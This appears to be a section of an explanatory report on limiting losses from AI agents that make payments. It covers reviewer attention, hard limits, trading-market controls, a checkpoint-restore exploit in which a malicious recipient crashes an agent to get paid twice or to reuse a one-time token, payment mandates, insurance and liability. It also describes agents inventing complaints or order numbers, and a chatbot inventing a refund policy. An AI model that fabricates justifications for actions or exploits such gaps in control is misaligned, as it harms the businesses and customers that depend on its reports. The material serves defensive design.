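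Human review can fail when reviewers see too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In Gurram's study, three annotators judged answers from task descriptions alone. Gurram used the tool results to check 18 cases in which most of the annotators disagreed with the validator. The results supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none.

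A refund alarm should show the conflict, for example that order 48213 belongs to a different customer, rather than a request to approve a payment. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents but only 3% of individual requests. This difference is consistent with people paying more attention when decisions are fewer and larger, although plans may instead just contain more to disagree with.

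*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and contrasts a system that refers five actions a day with one that refers five hundred. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for referring only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. The retailer, for example, might send clerks only the alarms about large refunds. Google DeepMind also expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down. A dishonest customer could send hundreds of odd but valid claims before a false one.

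*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists ways to keep reviewers alert, such as rotating them between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and auditing past decisions. It also recommends that nobody review output they benefit from, which would rule out a clerk whose bonus depends on how quickly refunds go out.

The retailer can measure its clerks' attention the way Anthropic measured the testers', by queueing refunds it knows are wrong and counting how many the clerks stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that overloaded review can fail long before any visible incident, so a falling count may be the only early sign of failure.

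## Limiting, undoing and paying for wrong transactions

Some invented facts will pass every check, and clerks will miss some of the alarms. The retailer can still cap the cost of a mistake in advance by setting hard limits, which are restrictions on the agent's actions that ordinary code enforces outside the model. These limits apply whatever the agent believes. For example, a payment service that rejects refunds over $100 enforces a hard limit, whereas a prompt that tells the agent never to refund more than $100 does not.

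### What each control reduces

The loss from a common-cause error depends on the rate, the share affected, the detection delay and the loss per case, and each control reduces at least one of these. In the earlier example, a renamed order-number field led the agent to match surnames, which cost the retailer $144,000 in six hours. The table shows what each control would do on its own in that case.

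| Control | Term it reduces | Loss | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid refunds based on a surname | Share affected | $0 | Clerks handle five more requests a minute |
| Cap such refunds at $50 each | Loss per case | At most $90,000 | Clerks handle the larger ones |
| Cap such refunds at one a minute | Rate | $28,800 | Four customers a minute have to wait |
| Hold every payment for an hour | Detection delay | $120,000 | Every customer waits an hour |
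| Rename the field for 1% of partner-shop orders first | Share affected | $1,440 | Changes take longer to reach everyone |
| Stop after 20 blank lookups in five minutes | Detection delay | About $1,200 | A false alarm holds up 100 refunds a minute |

Narrow permissions work best here because they remove the improvised route. The extra requests would keep two or three clerks busy, at half a minute per request, but only while the fault lasted.

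To catch an error that sends refunds to the wrong people, a cap must apply to a narrow category, such as refunds without a confirmed order number. A cap on the total value of refunds would miss the error, because the agent still makes 100 refunds a minute averaging $80 and the total looks normal. A cap on the total could have stopped Knight Capital's router, because that error multiplied the router's orders.

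A hold helps only if somebody finds the fault soon enough. With a one-hour hold, the retailer loses nothing if it finds the fault within the hour, but saves only a sixth of the money if finding it takes six hours. The retailer must also pick out the wrong refunds from the 6,000 in the queue, or recheck them all.

Gradual rollout depends on detection too. In six hours, the agent would make 18 wrong refunds among 36,000, and the retailer would have to find them before extending the change to everyone. Gradual rollout also doesn't help with a change that reaches all cases at once, such as a partner shop altering its own data.

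For the automatic stop, suppose one lookup in 100 normally returns a blank, or about five in any five minutes. The fault adds five a minute, so the count reaches 20 after about three minutes and 15 wrong refunds. Normal blanks alone would almost never reach 20 in five minutes. The stop counts the database's replies, so it works even if the agent never mentions the blanks. However, it detects only problems that somebody thought to count.

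### How securities markets limit automated orders

The SEC's market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it requires controls that reject orders above a pre-set credit or capital threshold, orders of an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial limits, so a customer cannot raise its own limits. Staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

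The rule covers orders from people and from software. SEC staff warn in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that errors in automated processes "can rapidly compound". A broker may check an order manually if people handle it entirely by hand, but the checks must be automated if any electronic system is involved in executing the trade. The same principle suits agents, since a person cannot check payments that code sends every 0.6 seconds.

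The rule sets no dollar amounts, so brokers choose their own thresholds and should be able to show how each one meaningfully limits their exposure. This allows the rule to fit very different businesses, but a broker can also set limits too high to have any effect. The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, still finds such weaknesses. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists firms that set unreasonable thresholds, raised limits temporarily without restoring them, excluded some types of order, or relied on several separate control systems without considering the total. The retailer could easily make the last mistake. If each of its 50 copies of the agent is allowed to pay out $10,000 an hour, together they can pay out $500,000 an hour.

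*Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry trade association FIA, recommends blocking any order for which nobody has set a size limit, and including orders still in progress when checking a trader's position against its limit. A trading strategy that repeats itself a set number of times should switch off until an authorised person restarts it. Firms should also compare their own trade records with the exchange's, as a retailer could do with its payment service. This shortens the detection delay, but it would not reveal that a payment went to the wrong customer if both records show the payment accurately.

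Exchanges can also halt trading. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* describes three US thresholds for falls in the S&P 500 share index since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% halts it for the rest of the day. Each share also has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

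Trading pauses begin automatically and last long enough for people to investigate. Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, is therefore only partly right to argue that they work at human speed and may come too late for agents. However, the trigger for a pause can measure the wrong thing. In Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, the price fell a long way but too gradually to trigger the pause.

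### When stopping does harm

If a trader buys too many shares by mistake and a kill switch then blocks every order, the firm can't sell the excess, even if the price falls. FIA therefore notes that a kill switch may block orders that increase risk but allow those that reduce it. Similarly, a limit on messages should never reject a request to cancel an order. Many exchanges can cancel a trader's outstanding orders when the trader's connection fails, but FIA wants this to be optional because cancelling can add to the risk.

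Refunds have fewer open positions, but some take several steps. Suppose a customer exchanges a lamp, and the agent charges for the new one before refunding the old one. Stopping the agent between the two steps leaves the customer paying for both. The retailer could design the stop to block new cases and let ordinary code complete or reverse the unfinished ones. If that code is the faulty part, a clerk has to take over.

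The retailer needs a way to stop the agent when individually acceptable payments turn out to share a false reason. FIA considers kill switches a last resort, possibly redundant where adequate controls screen every order. That argument is weaker for agents, because a size limit cannot detect that an $80 refund is based on an invented complaint.

### Restoring the agent does not restore the money

After a crash, a harness can restore an agent from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state. This does not reverse what the agent has done to other systems. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how a restored agent can pay twice:

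1. A user asks the agent to send $500 to Bob, and the harness saves a checkpoint before the payment.
2. The agent generates a random reference number and sends the payment. The bank pays Bob and records the reference.
3. The agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent.
4. The harness restores the checkpoint, so the agent has no record of having paid.
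5. The agent writes the payment request again, with a different reference. The bank finds no match for it and sends Bob another $500.

Banks and payment services use references to avoid paying twice. If a program repeats a request because it never received a reply, the service recognises the reference and does not pay again. This check relies on the second request matching the first. But a language model writes the request afresh each time, and small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output even at settings meant to remove randomness.

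Bob could cause the crash deliberately and repeat it, receiving another payment each time. Each payment would have a separate reference and look legitimate on its own. In a test with a simulated bank, all ten runs with a restore paid twice, and none of the ten without one did.

The test shows that the problem is real, but it used one model, Qwen3-32B, and the researchers placed the checkpoint where it would do harm. The random reference also accounts for much of the result. A conventional program would generate a new reference after a restore too, unless it had saved the old one before paying. The problem is therefore partly that the model was allowed to supply the reference.

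Zheng and colleagues found reports of similar problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including repeated charges and duplicate emails. None of the frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

A restore can also let an agent reuse a single-use permission. In another test, a manager gave approval to delete one customer's data through a one-time token, a digital pass. After the deletion, an employee restored the agent to the moment just after the approval and had it delete a different customer's data with the same token. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine, but failed when the server kept its own list of used tokens.

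The proposed remedy, ACRFence, records every irreversible tool call outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the record. If only details such as the reference or the time have changed, ACRFence returns the earlier result without paying again. If the amount or the recipient has changed, it blocks the call until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the work. It also warns an agent that is about to reuse a permission that has already been used up.

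Zheng and colleagues had not built ACRFence when they published its design, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call or be fooled. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) goes further by providing a working fix in the checkpointing software and testing five frameworks against a formal definition of what resuming should mean.

For ordinary refunds, a simpler option is for the retailer's harness to build the reference from the order number and the item, such as "48213-lamp", so that it stays the same however the agent words its request. The payment service would then refuse a second refund for that lamp. This does not help if the restored agent chooses a different order, so the harness should also keep a record of every case it has paid.

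Once money has gone to the wrong person, the retailer can only try to get it back. If it spends $4 of a clerk's time on each wrong refund and recovers 60% of them, the average loss falls from $80 to $36. Some payments cannot be recovered. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversible transactions among the properties that distinguish financial agents from other uses of language models. Lobstar Wilde's cryptocurrency could not be recovered once the recipient had sold it.

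### What an authorisation proves

Payment systems generally assume that a person clicks "buy". When an agent pays instead, the shop and the bank need evidence that somebody allowed it to. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose and has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets open standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* records permission in two signed documents called mandates, one for what the agent may buy and one for the payment.

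If the user is present, they see the exact basket and approve it on a screen that no language model controls. If not, they approve conditions in advance, such as running shoes for under $100. The shop later signs the exact basket, and the agent signs mandates that accept it on the user's behalf. Ordinary code at the shop and the payment companies then checks the signatures and whether the purchase meets the user's conditions. The signed records can serve as evidence in a dispute.

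This makes the user's conditions hard limits. If the agent tries to buy $150 shoes, the shop's code must reject the purchase, whatever the agent's reason. AP2 also recommends that the advance permission expire as soon as the task allows.

But code can test only the conditions in the mandate, which the agent drafts. AP2 does not specify how the agent works out what the user wants, so a user who approves the draft without reading it may authorise something they did not want. Even an accurate mandate does not record the agent's reasons for acting. Suppose a supervisor at the retailer signs a similar permission for refunds of up to $100 on damaged goods, and the agent invents a report of a broken lamp and refunds $80. The signature is genuine and the amount is within the limit, but nothing in the payment shows whether the lamp was broken. To check, the retailer needs a photograph from the customer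 or the lamp itself.

AP2 forbids an agent to present another advance permission until it has received a rejection of the previous one, which should prevent the agent from using one permission for several purchases. But an agent restored from a checkpoint may have no record that it already used the permission, so companies that verify these permissions should keep their own records of use, like the server that listed used tokens.

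These protocols are new. In early 2026, *SoK* described AP2 as a research proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation, and Stripe and Tempo's Machine Payments Protocol as the most mature of the systems it examined. Version 0.2 of AP2 added support for payments made without the user present.

### Insuring the remaining loss

Limits and authorisations leave some losses for somebody to bear. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), a set of rules for who pays when an agent fails. Published in April 2026, it leaves authorisation to systems such as AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. It uses three established financial tools:

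- **Escrow.** A third party holds the agent provider's fee until an evaluator confirms that the work is done, and otherwise returns it.
- **Collateral.** The provider deposits money that it can lose if the agent fails.
- **Underwriting.** An insurer charges a premium and promises to cover specified losses.

Escrow is enough when the user risks only the fee, as when an agent writes a report or makes a set of slides. An agent that trades or exchanges currency needs the user's money before anyone can judge the result, so the other two tools become relevant.

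In the paper's example, Andy wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The provider asks for a $2 fee, which goes into escrow. The underwriter quotes a premium of $0.20 and requires a $1 deposit from the provider. After both have paid, the system releases the $10. The provider then submits the bank's receipt, and an evaluator compares it with the signed agreement. If the exchange failed, Andy gets the fee back and can claim his loss up to the policy's limit. If Andy declines the premium or the provider refuses the deposit, the exchange can proceed only after Andy signs to accept the whole risk.

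The premium depends on the estimated probability of failure *p*, the sum at risk *M*, the deposit *D* and a margin *λ*:

premium = *p* × (*M* − *D*) × (1 + *λ*)

For a $1,000 transaction with a 5% chance of failure and a $200 deposit, the underwriter's expected payout is $40. A 20% margin brings the premium to $48.

Hua and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of 5,000 transactions with an average failure rate of 15%. With no margin on premiums, users' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. With a 10% margin, it ended $3,419 ahead. A 100% margin reduced the share of users who bought cover from 45% to 13%, and users' losses then fell by only 24%. Hua and colleagues sensibly conclude that an underwriter needs a margin to survive, but the debt could easily be due to chance, since premiums without a margin equal payouts on average.

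Accurate estimates mattered far more. An underwriter that took every risky transaction for a safe one, and charged accordingly, ended $67,483 in debt.

The simulation drew each failure independently, but the refund agent's worst failures are correlated. Suppose an underwriter insures the retailer against wrong refunds. It knows that 0.1% of refunds are wrong on average, so it charges 20% more than the expected claims and requires no deposit. The premium is just under 10 cents a refund, or $13,824 a day. If errors are independent, the underwriter pays out between $9,600 and $13,440 on about 95% of days, so the premiums nearly always cover the claims.

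If the same average comes from a fault that occurs one day in 50, the underwriter owes nothing on most days and $576,000, about 42 days' premiums, on the day of the fault. An underwriter that started without reserves would have a 56% chance of being unable to pay its first claim. Insuring more retailers would normally spread the risk, but if 100 similar retailers used the same faulty agent, the underwriter would owe $57.6 million on one day.

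The underwriter also has to know how often such faults happen. A new model has no history of them, and thousands of successful refunds are weak evidence of whether the next change to a database will go wrong. Hua and colleagues recognise that modelling risk is the main difficulty and call for tests of rare, severe failures.

Deposits protect better against a common-cause error because the money for each transaction is already set aside, but they are expensive at this volume. If the provider had to deposit the full $80 for every refund and wait a week for each evaluation, it would have about $81 million tied up at any time. A cap on the total payout for one fault would protect the underwriter, but the retailer would bear any loss above the cap.

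*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Hua telling the business magazine Fortune that "probability is not a guarantee". ARS replaces uncertainty about the agent with a fixed rule for compensation. The user still depends on the evaluator to recognise a failure and on the underwriter to have the money.

### What regulators and courts expect

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published on December 9, 2025, was its first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to a law firm's summary, Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report's section on generative AI, FINRA's *GenAI*, says that existing rules, including a broker's duty to supervise its business, continue to apply whatever technology the broker uses. It warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority",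 and that long chains of reasoning can make their actions hard to audit.

FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to involve people, how to track its decisions and how to restrict its behaviour, but it sets no limits or thresholds specific to agents. The hard limits come from the market-access rule, which predates such agents and already applies to a broker whose agent sends orders directly to an exchange.

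US banks have less guidance. Better Markets reports that in April the banking agencies revised their model risk guidance for the first time in 15 years, but excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The agencies promised a separate request for information.

Courts have so far treated AI as a tool of the company that uses it. In a Canadian case that Better Markets describes, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a made-up refund policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was legally separate from the company and responsible for itself, but a tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. A promise invented by the retailer's agent could therefore cost the retailer as much as an invented order number.

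In the United States, families sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it wrongly denied care to elderly patients by relying on a model it knew to be wrong 90% of the time. A court allowed the case to continue and ordered the company to disclose information about the algorithm. The court has not established that the allegations are true.

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another and owes them duties. Duke law professor Deborah DeMott, whom Better Markets quotes, explains that an AI system cannot be an agent in this sense. The company that deploys the system therefore cannot shift responsibility to it. Better Markets, which favours strong accountability, expects courts to move towards something close to strict liability, though neither case establishes this. Under strict liability, a company would have to pay for the harm even if it had not intended or foreseen it.

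Lichtenberg writes that nobody currently has to compensate a user whose own agent loses their money. Air Canada's customer was in a better position because the system they relied on belonged to the airline. When the refund agent pays a stranger, the retailer is in the weaker position of Lichtenberg's user, since it chose the agent and lost its own money. The retailer bears the loss unless it can recover the payment or its contract with the agent's supplier covers the error.
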